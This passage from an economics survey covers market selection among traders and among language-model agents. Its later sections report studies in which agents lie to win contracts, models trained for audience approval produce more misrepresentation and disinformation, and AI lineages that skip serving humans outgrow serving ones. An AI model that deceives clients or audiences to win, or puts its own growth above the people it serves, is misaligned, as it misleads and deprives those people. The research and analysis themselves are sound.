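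Condie studied traders who dislike unknown odds. They consider a range of probabilities and choose the portfolio whose worst case is best. According to Blume and Easley, he found that such traders can survive if the economy as a whole faces no risk, because they can hold a safe portfolio. They then have no effect on prices. If the economy faces risk and the true probabilities lie well inside their range, they vanish when they compete with traders who know those probabilities.

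### Separating caution from patience

In standard utility functions, γ measures both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to shift consumption between dates. A trader who saves more when expected returns rise must therefore have a γ below 1, which means they are less risk-averse than most economic models assume. This weakens the example of the optimist who survives by saving too much.

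With recursive preferences, a trader can be very cautious about risk and still save more when returns look attractive. Mistaken traders who think their favourite bets are unusually profitable may therefore save enough to make up for their losses on those bets, without being reckless.

Norman lists Borovička's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (2020) among the work in which traders with differing beliefs survive. Massari also notes in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (2017) that the market selection hypothesis can fail in this setting.

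Recursive preferences do not protect every kind of trader. *Loss aversion, survival and asset prices* (Easley and Yang, 2015) models competition between investors who feel losses more strongly than gains and investors who have recursive preferences. The loss-averse investors vanish if their portfolios are further than their competitors' from the one an investor with logarithmic utility would choose. That portfolio follows the Kelly rule, so survival in the model depends partly on how close each investor comes to the rule.

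### When beliefs change what is true

The standard model treats the probabilities as given. But if most investors expect a recession and cut their spending, they may cause one. Norman studied an economy in which the state of the world depends on the beliefs backed by the most wealth.

One of his examples can be restated in terms of booms and slumps. Two traders start with equal wealth. One believes that each year brings a boom with probability 0.6, and the other believes that each year brings a slump with probability 0.6. The true probability of a boom is 0.6 if the market's wealth-weighted average forecast favours a boom, and 0.4 otherwise.

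If the first year is a boom, the optimist's share rises to 60% and the market's forecast of a boom becomes 0.52. The optimist is now right and tends to gain more wealth. In Norman's simulated run, the optimist takes over after a volatile period. If the economy had started with a slump, the pessimist would probably have won. Each belief is accurate only when the trader who holds it is rich enough, so early luck can decide which belief the market selects.

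### Lucky traders in large markets

Blume and Easley rejected arguments that rely on infinitely many traders. Massari (2014), in *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!*, defends a continuum of traders as an approximation, because a developed market contains many people with similar strategies and there may never be enough rounds of trading to tell the best of them from the next best.

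Suppose a coin's probability of heads is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and then stays fixed. Skilled traders know how it was drawn and update their forecasts by Bayes's rule after each toss, so their beliefs are correct. Each unskilled trader is certain of a single probability from the start, and as a group their beliefs cover every value. All traders are equally patient, markets are complete and total consumption is constant.

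Massari showed that the outcome then depends on γ. The skilled group vanishes if γ is below 1, survives alongside the other group if γ is 1, and takes over if γ is above 1. The table applies his formula to a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, with both groups starting at equal consumption.

| Tosses | Skilled group's share, γ = 0.5 | Skilled group's share, γ = 1 | Skilled group's share, γ = 2 |
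|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 50% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 1.7% | 50% | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 95% |

The reason is the same as in the example of the two savers. Almost every unskilled trader thinks the price is wrong and expects to profit from it. If γ is below 1, this leads them to save more than skilled traders, who see no such opportunity. Most unskilled traders lose nearly everything, but those who happened to believe the probability was close to 0.6 do extremely well, and they also started out saving more than the skilled traders.

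The skilled group would recover if the number of traders were finite. Among 100 unskilled traders, for example, even the one closest to the truth would almost always be slightly wrong, and that error would eventually lose the trader more wealth than extra saving had gained. This doesn't happen with a continuum, because for any trader who is slightly wrong, there is another closer to the truth.

The price of heads approaches 0.6 whichever group wins, because the unskilled traders who survive are those whose beliefs match the tosses. An economist therefore can't tell from prices alone whether the market selected the people who understood it. The skilled traders may have vanished, and nobody could have predicted which of the unskilled traders would survive.

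Copying successful traders does not guarantee survival. Massari (2017) considered a market in which two equally inaccurate traders take turns in the lead and a third always copies the leader. The third trader switches only after the new leader has overtaken the old one, and until then copies the trader who is doing worse. The resulting losses add up, and the copier vanishes even if switching costs nothing.

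### Identical choices and shared ruin

In the standard model, traders keep some consumption for every outcome they think possible. Kuhle (2015), in *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, examines what happens when people must make all-or-nothing choices. In his example, one ferry is well maintained and another leaks. All rational passengers board the good ferry, while irrational passengers may board either. If the good ferry sinks and the leaking one does not, only irrational passengers survive.

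In his model, entrepreneurs choose between two technologies in each period. Technology A is the right choice with probability P, above one half, and otherwise B is. Anyone who chooses wrongly leaves the market. A rational entrepreneur always chooses A. If P is 0.9, the chance that any rational entrepreneur is left is about 35% after ten periods and 0.5% after fifty. The number of rational entrepreneurs at the start makes no difference, because they all make the same choice and so all leave in the same period.

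Suppose that entrepreneurs of another type each choose at random, picking A 90% of the time and B 10%. Each has an 82% chance of surviving a period, compared with 90% for a rational entrepreneur. But if a million of them start and B is right once in ten periods, about 39,000 will still be in business at the end, while all the rational entrepreneurs will have gone out of business.

Kuhle assumes a continuum of people, so some members of the mixed type always survive. If there were only a million of them, probably none would be left after fifty periods in which B was right five times. Unless new entrepreneurs enter, selection in this model eventually removes everyone. The rational type can be wiped out much sooner, since one bad period is enough.

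Rational fund managers can all fail together even if each one diversifies. Kuhle considered managers who lose their jobs if their return falls below a minimum. Rational managers reduce their risk by holding a little of every asset, so they all hold the same market portfolio. Irrational managers put everything into one asset picked at random. Each irrational manager is more likely to fail, but in a severe crash every rational manager can lose their job, while the few irrational managers whose assets still do well keep theirs.

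This holds only if the managers have no cheap way to insure against a crash and the closures are permanent. If rational managers could keep some cash in reserve, as a Kelly gambler does, a crash would cost them money without forcing them out of the market.

Traders who use similar software are more likely to make the same mistakes. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, Zhang (2026) modelled traders who follow disciplined strategies alongside traders who rely on emotion or rules of thumb. He assumed that disciplined traders profit from the others' mistakes and make it easier for everyone to trade, so each type benefits from the other. In his numerical example, 37.5% of traders are disciplined in the long run. If the disciplined traders' extra costs fell to zero, as cheaper AI-based trading might allow, their share would rise to 62.5%, but the others would not disappear.

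Zhang also suggested that when many traders respond to the same data with similar models, they may start to harm each other, and a small change could then tip the market from one type to the other. His payoffs are assumed rather than derived from a model of prices, so the example shows only that coexistence is possible. Kuhle's calculation gives a more concrete reason for concern about identical programs, because it assumes only that they make the same choice and that none of them can recover from a loss.

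### How long selection takes

Even when accurate traders are certain to drive out inaccurate ones, doing so may take a very long time. Yan calibrated his model to estimate how fast investors with incorrect beliefs would disappear if everyone had the same preferences, and described the process as "excessively slow".

Suppose total consumption grows by 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Investors who know the average start with half of the consumption, and equally patient investors who overestimate it start with the other half. The table shows how long the optimists' share typically takes to fall to 1%.

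| Optimists' estimate of average growth | Years if γ = 1 | Years if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 83 | 248 |
| 2.5% | 331 | 993 |
| 2.25% | 1,323 | 3,970 |

These figures have the same cause as the results of Yan's calibration, though they do not come from it. Growth varies so much from year to year that a short record gives only a rough estimate of the average. Detecting an error of half a percentage point in that average, at two standard errors, would take about 144 years of data. Investors who make this error win many of their bets for decades, and they lose wealth no faster than the evidence against them accumulates.

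Most people do not invest for that long. With γ at 1 and an estimate of 2.5%, the optimists' share would typically fall from 50% to about 36% over forty years. New investors would replace them long before selection had finished, and the newcomers' beliefs would not necessarily be more accurate.

There is some evidence that competition does not drive out noise traders. *Are the least successful traders those most likely to exit the market?* (Ma, Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues, 2021) used records of traders' survival to test this, and found that new generations of traders became increasingly ill-disciplined over the period studied. During the financial crisis of 2008–09, the proportion of noise traders rose, and traders showed a stronger disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning investments too soon and hold on to losing ones.

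Even slow entry by new investors can offset selection. Suppose the wealth of mistaken investors grows 1.4% a year more slowly than that of accurate investors, roughly the rate for an estimate of 2.5% when γ is 1, and that 1% of all wealth passes to newcomers each year. If half of the newcomers are mistaken, the mistaken investors' share of wealth settles at about 24%. If all of them are mistaken, it settles at about 71%.

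Selection is faster when traders can repeat a bet thousands of times a day. It is slowest when people disagree about something that changes slowly, such as the long-run growth of an economy, because each year provides only one more observation.

| Assumption of the standard result | What can survive when it fails | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Traders' own bets set prices | Overconfident traders can have higher average wealth, but any finite group of them still vanishes in Blume and Easley's version | De Long and colleagues; Blume and Easley |
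| Markets are complete | Optimists who save more than accurate traders | Blume and Easley |
| People can borrow against all future income | Traders with differing beliefs | Cao, cited by Norman |
| Total consumption has an upper limit | Mistaken traders who are less risk averse | Yan; Muraviev |
| Consumption or relative risk aversion has an upper limit | Mistaken traders with the same preferences, or their effect on prices after they vanish | Kogan and colleagues |
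| One number measures both caution and willingness to postpone consumption | Traders with differing beliefs | Borovička, cited by Norman |
| The true probabilities do not depend on traders | Whichever belief gains an early lead | Norman |
| There are finitely many traders | Lucky traders, while prices stay accurate | Massari |
| No one has to make all-or-nothing bets | Some members of groups that choose differently from one another | Kuhle |
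| No new traders arrive | A lasting share of mistaken traders | Calculation above |

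## What markets select in learning algorithms and language-model agents

Most traders in the models so far hold fixed beliefs. But many trading programs adjust their bets as results come in, so a market selects among learning methods. Easley and colleagues worked out which ones survive in the standard complete-markets model when traders reinvest all their wealth.

### Regret and survival

An algorithm's regret is how much less it has earned than the best fixed strategy chosen with hindsight. Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, and a program puts half its money on heads each time. The best fixed choice in hindsight was 70%, which would have left the program with 2.28 times as much money at the same prices. The program's regret is the natural logarithm of this ratio, 0.82.

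If traders A and B start with equal wealth, their regrets exactly determine their relative wealth, because prices and the hindsight benchmark are the same for both and cancel out of the comparison. The natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wealth to B's equals B's regret minus A's. If A's regret is 1 and B's is 3, A is about 7.4 times as rich as B, however long they have traded.

An agent therefore survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's, and it vanishes if the gap grows without limit. Computer scientists had used an easier test, calling an algorithm a no-regret learner if its average regret per round tends to zero. The best no-regret learners for this kind of betting guarantee that total regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, even if an opponent picks the outcomes.

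In a market, this guarantee may not be enough. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. One trader is a Bayesian who initially considers 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 equally likely to be the true probability and rules out all others. The other is a no-regret learner with no list of candidates, which bets according to the proportion of heads so far, after counting one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. In the table, the traders start with equal wealth and exactly 60% of the tosses are heads.

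| Tosses | Learner's total regret | Learner's regret per toss | Bayesian's total regret | Learner's share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.10 | 0.021 | 0.89 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 4.40 | 0.00044 | 1.10 | 3.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.70 | 0.0000067 | 1.10 | 0.4% |

The learner's regret per toss becomes tiny, but its total regret keeps rising because it has to estimate the probability from scratch and its small remaining errors add up. The Bayesian's total regret levels off. The Bayesian does as well as if it had divided its money equally among three accounts, each of which always bets according to one candidate probability. The account that bets on 0.6 grows as fast as the wealth of a trader who knows the truth, so the Bayesian always has at least a third as much as that trader.

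Even a trader who knows a coin's probability of heads has some regret, because the share of tosses that land heads rarely equals that probability exactly. Easley and colleagues show that this regret averages about 0.5, however long the trading lasts. If two learners both have regret that grows logarithmically, but with different coefficients, the one with the larger coefficient vanishes.

### Bayesians who are slightly wrong

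The Bayesian's advantage depends on the true probability being on its list. If the list were 0.5, 0.59 and 0.7, the Bayesian would soon settle on 0.59 and then lose about 0.0002 per toss. After 10,000 tosses it would still be 3.4 times as rich as the learner. The learner would overtake it after about 17,000 tosses, and after 50,000 the Bayesian would hold about 0.2% of their combined wealth.

Easley and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation of a million rounds. A Bayesian learner whose closest theory was 0.8, when the true value was 0.7, held at least half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 rounds. In the second half of the simulation, a learner whose list of theories included the true value held almost all the wealth.

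Small errors in updating can be just as damaging. Consider a Bayesian whose hypotheses include the truth but whose updates are slightly off. Each round, at random, it gives the latest toss 10% too much weight and its earlier beliefs 10% too little, or the reverse. These errors average zero, but they still reduce the weight on old tosses, because multiplying it by 0.9 in one round and by 1.1 in another leaves 99% of it. After 200 rounds, an old toss typically has about 37% of its original weight. The Bayesian's beliefs therefore depend mainly on recent tosses and never settle, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

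A correct Bayesian can also adapt too slowly. Suppose it considers two possible chances of heads for a coin, 0.6 and 0.4, and the true chance is 0.6 for the first thousand tosses. If the chance then drops to 0.4, the Bayesian typically needs about another thousand tosses to undo what it has learnt.

Easley and colleagues propose two remedies. In the first, the Bayesian adds a small weight to every theory after each round, so it never effectively rules any out. Its regret stays bounded if the truth never changes and grows only logarithmically if the truth switches among its theories a limited number of times. In the second, the program bets like a Bayesian while simulating a no-regret learner, and it switches permanently to that learner's strategy if it falls too far behind.

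These results concern wealth that compounds. An algorithm that bids for advertising space from a fixed monthly budget may learn slowly and still make money every month. Slow learning threatens its survival only if past results determine its future budget. Programs that sell services often don't compound their wealth either, so experiments with them have to specify how a poor result leads to removal.

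### Agents that go bankrupt

One way to select among agents is to give each an account and remove it when its money runs out. *Economy of Minds* (2026) does this with language models that each have their own instructions, a fixed bid and a stock of wealth. The paper includes a theorem that bankruptcy and replacement push the surviving bids towards the payoff that the best available specialist can expect, provided that the same situation keeps recurring and payoffs do not drift. An agent that bids 11 for a turn worth 10 loses 1 each time it wins and eventually goes bankrupt, so no agent has to calculate what a turn is worth for overbidders to be removed.

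The same process can change how agents behave. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran markets of 20 agents for 25 rounds. The agents all used the same language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each round, all 20 had to solve the same arithmetic problem, which combined two products of five-digit numbers.

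Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The experimenters then charged agents under one of two rules. In the accuracy market, an agent paid 500 units for each wrong answer. In the token market, it paid nothing for errors but one unit for every token it wrote. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. The program replaced it by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The instruction to Claude did not mention accuracy, length or money. Like Alchian's travellers, who did not know which road had the petrol stations, the agents never learnt the payment rule. They also received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan or adapt.

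Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral version ten times. It had no payments, and each round the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. The table gives averages over the ten runs.

| Market | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
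| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payment rules explain the direction of these changes. In the accuracy market, an agent breaks even if it gets 80% of its answers right. The original agents got 37% right and lost an average of 215 units a round, enough to bankrupt them in about five rounds. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens an answer, and the original agents lost about 209 units a round. The final agents, at 160 tokens, were still losing money on average, so selection had not finished when the experiment stopped.

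The prompts changed to suit each market. Late prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", while one in the token market began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single original prompt.

### What the neutral market controls for

The neutral market is needed to distinguish the effect of selection from the effect of rewriting. If Claude tends to make prompts longer and more careful whenever it rewrites them, accuracy would rise even if profit had no effect on which prompts got copied. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in the neutral runs, which suggests that Claude may have this tendency, but with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant.

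Pilgrim and colleagues therefore compared the final rounds of each market with those of the neutral market. Accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market, and both accuracy and token use were significantly lower in the token market. The longer answers in the accuracy market could have come from rewriting alone. The fall in accuracy in the token market is the strongest result, because any habit of the rewriter seems to have pushed accuracy up.

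The comparison may understate the effect of selection in the accuracy market. Few agents there went bankrupt after the early rounds, so each run produced only about 18 new prompts, compared with about 50 in the neutral market. The rewriter therefore had fewer chances to raise accuracy independently of selection.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell in the token market because it depended on using tokens, which cost money. Wrong answers themselves neither cost nor earned anyone anything. Biologists call two traits correlated when they change together under selection because they share a mechanism. A language model multiplies large numbers more reliably if it writes out the steps, which uses tokens. Selection for short answers therefore removed the steps and reduced accuracy.

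Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The correlation was about as strong within each market, including the neutral one, so it came from the model rather than the payment rules. In principle, such a link can help people as well as harm them. If the habit that made an agent cheap to run also made it truthful, a market that rewarded only low running costs would produce truthful agents.

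Pilgrim and colleagues chose traits that researchers already knew were linked. Someone who sets prices for real agents may discover which traits are linked only after the population has changed. The experiment also used one model and one kind of task, after a pilot in which the experimenters adjusted the settings. It shows that selection can work this way, but not how often it does.

### Models trained to win over an audience

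Developers can change a model directly through training, without waiting for agents to go bankrupt. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write messages that an audience preferred. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source.

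The audience was 20 fictional characters played by another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and the audience chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the winning message. In a second version of the training, the model also learnt to predict the audience's comments. They tested each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new cases per task, and used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to flag harmful messages.

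The table shows results for the second version of the training. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself.

| Task and measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won | 50% | 50.5% | 50% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: contests won | 50% | 53.0% | 50% | 54.9% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
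| Elections: populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: contests won | 50% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The harmful share rose in nine of the ten comparisons, but most of the increases were small. Llama's misrepresentation rose by 0.32 percentage points, or about three pitches in 1,024. When El and Zou had GPT-4o check the untrained Llama's pitches three times, the results varied by more than that. The evidence is much firmer for Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose from about 17 posts to 49 and barely differed between repeated checks.

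The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The measures are also broad. "Disinformation" here means any number or statistic that is not in the source. That includes a death toll of 80 where the article reported at least 78, and it would also include a correct figure from elsewhere.

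El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The trained models again won more contests. Misrepresentation and populist language again rose, by an average of 18% and 19% of their starting levels respectively, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Some of the harm therefore depended on what a particular audience liked, rather than always accompanying success.

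To check whether real people shared the simulated audience's tastes, El and Zou asked 38 participants to choose between pitches from the trained and untrained Llama. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its 55.9% with the simulated audience. Each person made about 24 choices, but the statistical test treats all 925 as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result. The participants could not return a product that failed to match its description.

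The models in the experiment adapted, as the term is used for real firms, and no unsuccessful models disappeared. Developers can adapt a commercial model in the same way by training it on sales or clicks, so such changes could spread well before a competitor went out of business.

### Agents that bid for contracts

In the third experiment, the agents changed their own instructions. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its true costs, skills and delivery times. A client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. Another copy of GPT-4o compared each statement with the bidder's profile and counted the lies.

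In one scenario, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for no more than $5,000. The first bidder can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. The second needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can truthfully promise what the client wants, so both have a reason to lie.

After a session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its strategy once. The table shows the results for agents whose instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

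| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Contests with at least one lie, before and after | Statements containing a lie, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8%, 44% | 88%, 94% | 52%, 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4%, 20% | 84%, 92% | 40%, 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2%, 32% | 88%, 92% | 44%, 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6%, 48% | 94%, 98% | 64%, 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10%, 40% | 86%, 90% | 36%, 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4%, 36% | 90%, 96% | 54%, 70% |

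All six models won more contracts after the rewrite and lied in more of their statements. But before the rewrite they had already lied in at least 84% of contests, and they won hardly any. DeepSeek also had the largest increase in its share of statements with a lie, 20 points, but the smallest increase in win rate, 16 points. The agents may have learnt to persuade better in ways other than lying, such as by addressing the client's requirements more directly.

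The low starting figures come from single-proposal contests in which the first bidder won at most 12% of the time and the second at most 8%, so the client seems usually to have rejected both. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from persuading a reluctant client to accept any bid at all.

In a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, Ying and colleagues also steered some agents towards honesty or deception during the rewrite. Honesty-guided agents could win too, and Gemini won every contract. But about 40% of the statements by honesty-guided Gemini and Kimi agents contained a lie, and these agents made more separate false claims per contest than agents without guidance. The test shows the effect of advice to be honest, which these agents only partly followed.

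When agents applied a strategy developed in one scenario to nine others, Gemini and Qwen won every contract with a deceptive strategy, while Qwen won 67% with an honesty-guided one. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers more easily. This is plausible, because a false promise to meet the deadline works in any trade, while an honest bidder has to find something it does better.

Ying and colleagues also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but the experiment did not introduce honest newcomers into a population of deceivers, and each agent rewrote its strategy only once. The client never discovered the truth, so a bidder who promised 14 days and took 21 lost nothing. They acknowledge that the arena leaves out long-term reputation, the main thing that might let honest bidders recover.

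### What the payment rule rewards

In these experiments, the researchers decided what earned money or approval, and their choices largely determined what spread. If Pilgrim and colleagues had charged a tenth of a unit per token instead of one, the original agents would have earned about 69 units a round and almost none would have gone bankrupt. Terse agents would have earned more, 84 units, but the market removed only agents that ran out of money, so little would have pushed accuracy down.

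If the market had also kept the fine of 500 for errors, an agent with 94% accuracy that used 443 tokens would have earned about 26 units a round, and one with 10% accuracy that used 160 tokens would have lost about 366. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that priced both accuracy and token use, although most buyers care about both quality and cost.

A penalty can protect honest bidders in the same way, but only if someone detects the lies. Suppose a contract is worth 1,000 in profit, a liar wins half of its bids and an honest agent wins a tenth. The honest agent expects a profit of 100 per bid, while the liar expects 500 before any penalty. A penalty of 800 makes the two equally profitable if clients always detect the lie, but it has to be 8,000 if they detect only one lie in ten.

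The token market is the closest of these experiments to a test of human-serving agents. Agents there received 100 units whether their answers were right or wrong, so they were not paid for the tokens they spent on getting the answer right for the user. Agents that spent more tokens this way went bankrupt sooner, and their prompts were less likely to be copied. In the accuracy market, spending tokens on getting the answer right saved agents from fines, and nearly all of them came to do it.

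The token market also replaced about 10% of its agents each round, and a round takes only as long as giving 20 short answers. American concrete plants disappeared at roughly 8% a year. A new agent began with a close copy of a successful prompt, whereas the founder of a new concrete plant has to learn the trade.

People can set rules other than payment. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, it rejected the job that used election material but accepted the jobs for sales and social media.

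## Giving output to people as a lower rate of reinvestment

In the experiments with language models, researchers chose which behaviour would cost an agent money. An agent that serves people is at a disadvantage without any such choice, because it cannot reinvest what it gives them. Giving wealth away affects an agent's share in the same way as consuming it. Blume and Easley's 1992 result on savings rates therefore applies, and an equally accurate rival that saves more will eventually hold nearly all the wealth.

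Giving output to people is exactly equivalent to reinvesting at a lower rate if the agents being compared earn the same return, grow only from their own earnings and get nothing back for what they give.

### How fast a generous agent loses its share

Suppose two agents each start with 100 units of capital and earn 10% a year. One reinvests all its gains, and the other gives half of them to people. After a year they have 110 and 105, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of 110/105 every year. The generous agent's share of their combined wealth falls from half to 1% when the ratio reaches 99 to 1, which takes

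log 99 / log(1.10/1.05) ≈ 99 years.

If both earn 100% a year, they have 200 and 150 after the first year. The ratio then grows by a third every year, and the fall to 1% takes about 16 years. More generally, if the agents earn a return r and the generous one gives away a fraction g of its gains, the time is

log 99 / log((1 + r) / (1 + (1 − g)r)).

| Fraction of gains given to people | Years to fall from half to 1%, at a 10% return | Years to fall from half to 1%, at a 100% return |
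|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,052 | 917 |
| 10% | 503 | 90 |
| 50% | 99 | 16 |
| 100% | 48 | 7 |

The fall is faster at high returns because the same fraction of gains is a larger fraction of wealth. An agent that starts with 100 units, gains 10% and gives away half the gain has given away 5 of its 110 units, or about 4.5% of its wealth. This lowers its survival index about as much as believing that a coin lands heads 45% of the time when the true figure is 60%, if the agent makes one such bet a year. At a 100% return, half the gains is 25% of wealth.

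Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find the same kind of decline in a model of AI lineages, which are families of systems that share a policy. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. Some systems spend a fraction of their resources on a service to humans, and others spend everything on copying themselves. If humans help all lineages equally, selection favours the systems that provide no service, however few resources the service takes.

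In their example, service uses 5% of a lineage's resources in each AI generation, and a human generation spans 50 AI generations. If a human generation lasts 25 years, that means one training cycle every six months. Over a human generation, the serving lineage's size relative to its selfish rival falls to 0.95^50, or about 7.7%, of its starting value. If the two started out equal, the selfish lineage would then hold about 93% of the total and the serving lineage about 7%. A selfish lineage that started at a thousandth of the other's size would need about 135 AI generations to catch up.

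The amount people receive each year can grow even as their share shrinks. When both agents earn 10%, people receive 5 units in the first year and about 626 in the hundredth, while their share of the two agents' combined gains falls from 25% to about 0.5%. If people must compete with the faster-growing agent to buy land and electricity, the falling share may matter more to them than the rising amount.

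### The strategy-stealing assumption

An agent could avoid this decline by reinvesting everything now and giving output to people later. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives the best-known version of this reply. The name comes from an argument about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a method that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method.

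Christiano, an AI safety researcher, similarly assumed that people could match any plan an AI system with other aims might follow to gain lasting influence, by having their own AI systems follow an equivalent plan with similar resources. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) compares a utilitarian with an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. They would gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they eventually made with them.

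Carlsmith also distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. A parent who is bad at fighting can still keep their children safe by hiring a security guard. Similarly, people could be much worse workers than AI systems and still keep up, if capable systems work on their behalf.

#### Paying later

Suppose an agent with 100 units of capital earns 10% a year, reinvests everything for 50 years and then starts giving away a tenth of its gains. In year 51 it gives people about 117 units, while an agent that had given away half its gains from the start would give about 57. The first agent also loses share much more slowly once it starts giving, because a tenth of its gains is less than 1% of its wealth. How fast an agent loses share depends on the fraction of its wealth that it gives away, so a rich agent can give a lot and still grow almost as fast.

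The people alive during those 50 years receive nothing from the agent that waits, but would have received about 1,047 units in total from the one that gave steadily.

The promise also has to last. If there is a 1% chance each year that the agent or its owner abandons the plan, the chance that it survives 50 years is about 60%. Carlsmith points out that agents indifferent to what their successors value don't have to spend resources keeping those values fixed. There may also never be a natural date to start giving, because while rivals continue to grow, an agent that waits another year will always have more to give, and one that starts giving will always begin to lose share.

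Christiano granted that people who care less about the distant future than their rivals will have less influence over it. He thought this might give AI systems with other aims a "one-time advantage" without changing the basic dynamics. Wei Dai objected in a reply to the post that even a one-time loss could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value. Dai also doubted that an agent that defers to its user's short-term wishes could match a rival that plans far ahead. Christiano answered that a user's short-term wish could be to acquire resources that remain under the user's control.

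#### Who owns the wealth

Living costs can put an owner at a limited disadvantage, as a single loss would. Suppose two people own agents that earn 10% a year, and each person spends £9,000 a year on living. One starts with £100,000 and the other with £10 million, a ratio of 1 to 100. After 50 years the ratio is about 1 to 920, but it never goes beyond 1 to 991. Spending £9,000 a year for ever has the same effect on an owner's long-run wealth as starting with £90,000 less, which is 90% of the poorer owner's starting wealth and 0.9% of the richer owner's.

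At a 100% return, the same living costs are equivalent to starting with only £9,000 less, and the ratio never exceeds about 1 to 110. Faster growth therefore makes a fixed cost easier to bear, although it makes giving away a fixed fraction of gains more damaging. The advantage disappears if living costs rise with the economy, because they then take a roughly constant fraction of wealth.

A person with less than £90,000 and a 10% return would eventually run out of money, and a person with nothing has no agent reinvesting on their behalf. Strategy-stealing therefore helps only people who own enough capital. Everyone else depends on gifts from owners or agents, and those gifts reduce the givers' reinvestment.

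Copying a rival's savings rate also has a downside for those who can afford it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI* models households that expect ownership of AI systems to determine who benefits from automated labour. They save aggressively to get ahead of one another, which could push interest rates to 10–16%. Because they all do this, none gains a relative advantage, but all consume less.

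Carlsmith thinks coordination can solve problems of this kind, since all the households would be better off if they all saved less. He worries more about "locust-like" rivals, which want growth for its own sake and so have no reason to agree to slow down.

#### Costs that cannot wait

Some things, such as food, medicine and protection from attack, are useless to people if they arrive late. Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail humans as one reason strategy-stealing may fail. Another is refusing to lie, cheat or steal when rivals will. These disadvantages recur every year, and an agent cannot make up for them later.

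Suppose an agent that cares about people's lungs pays for filters on its power stations and earns 9.5% a year, while a rival without filters earns 10%. The first agent's share would take about 1,000 years to fall from half to 1%. A loss of half a percentage point may be tolerable for a long time, but protection against a hostile rival could reduce the agent's return by much more.

Concern for people can also weaken an agent's bargaining position. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai describes a game between two players, A and B. A assigns a value of 3 to its own victory, 2 to B's victory and 0 to a disaster in which both lose. B assigns 3 to its own victory and 0 to everything else.

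A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. If A passes, B has the same options and the same odds from pressing. If B also passes, each has a 50% chance of winning.

B would press, since pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and an even chance is worth only 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders at once. The two players have the same moves and the same odds, but A would rather lose to B than risk a disaster. An agent that wants people to stay alive may give in to a reckless rival for the same reason.

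### Chassang's farming game

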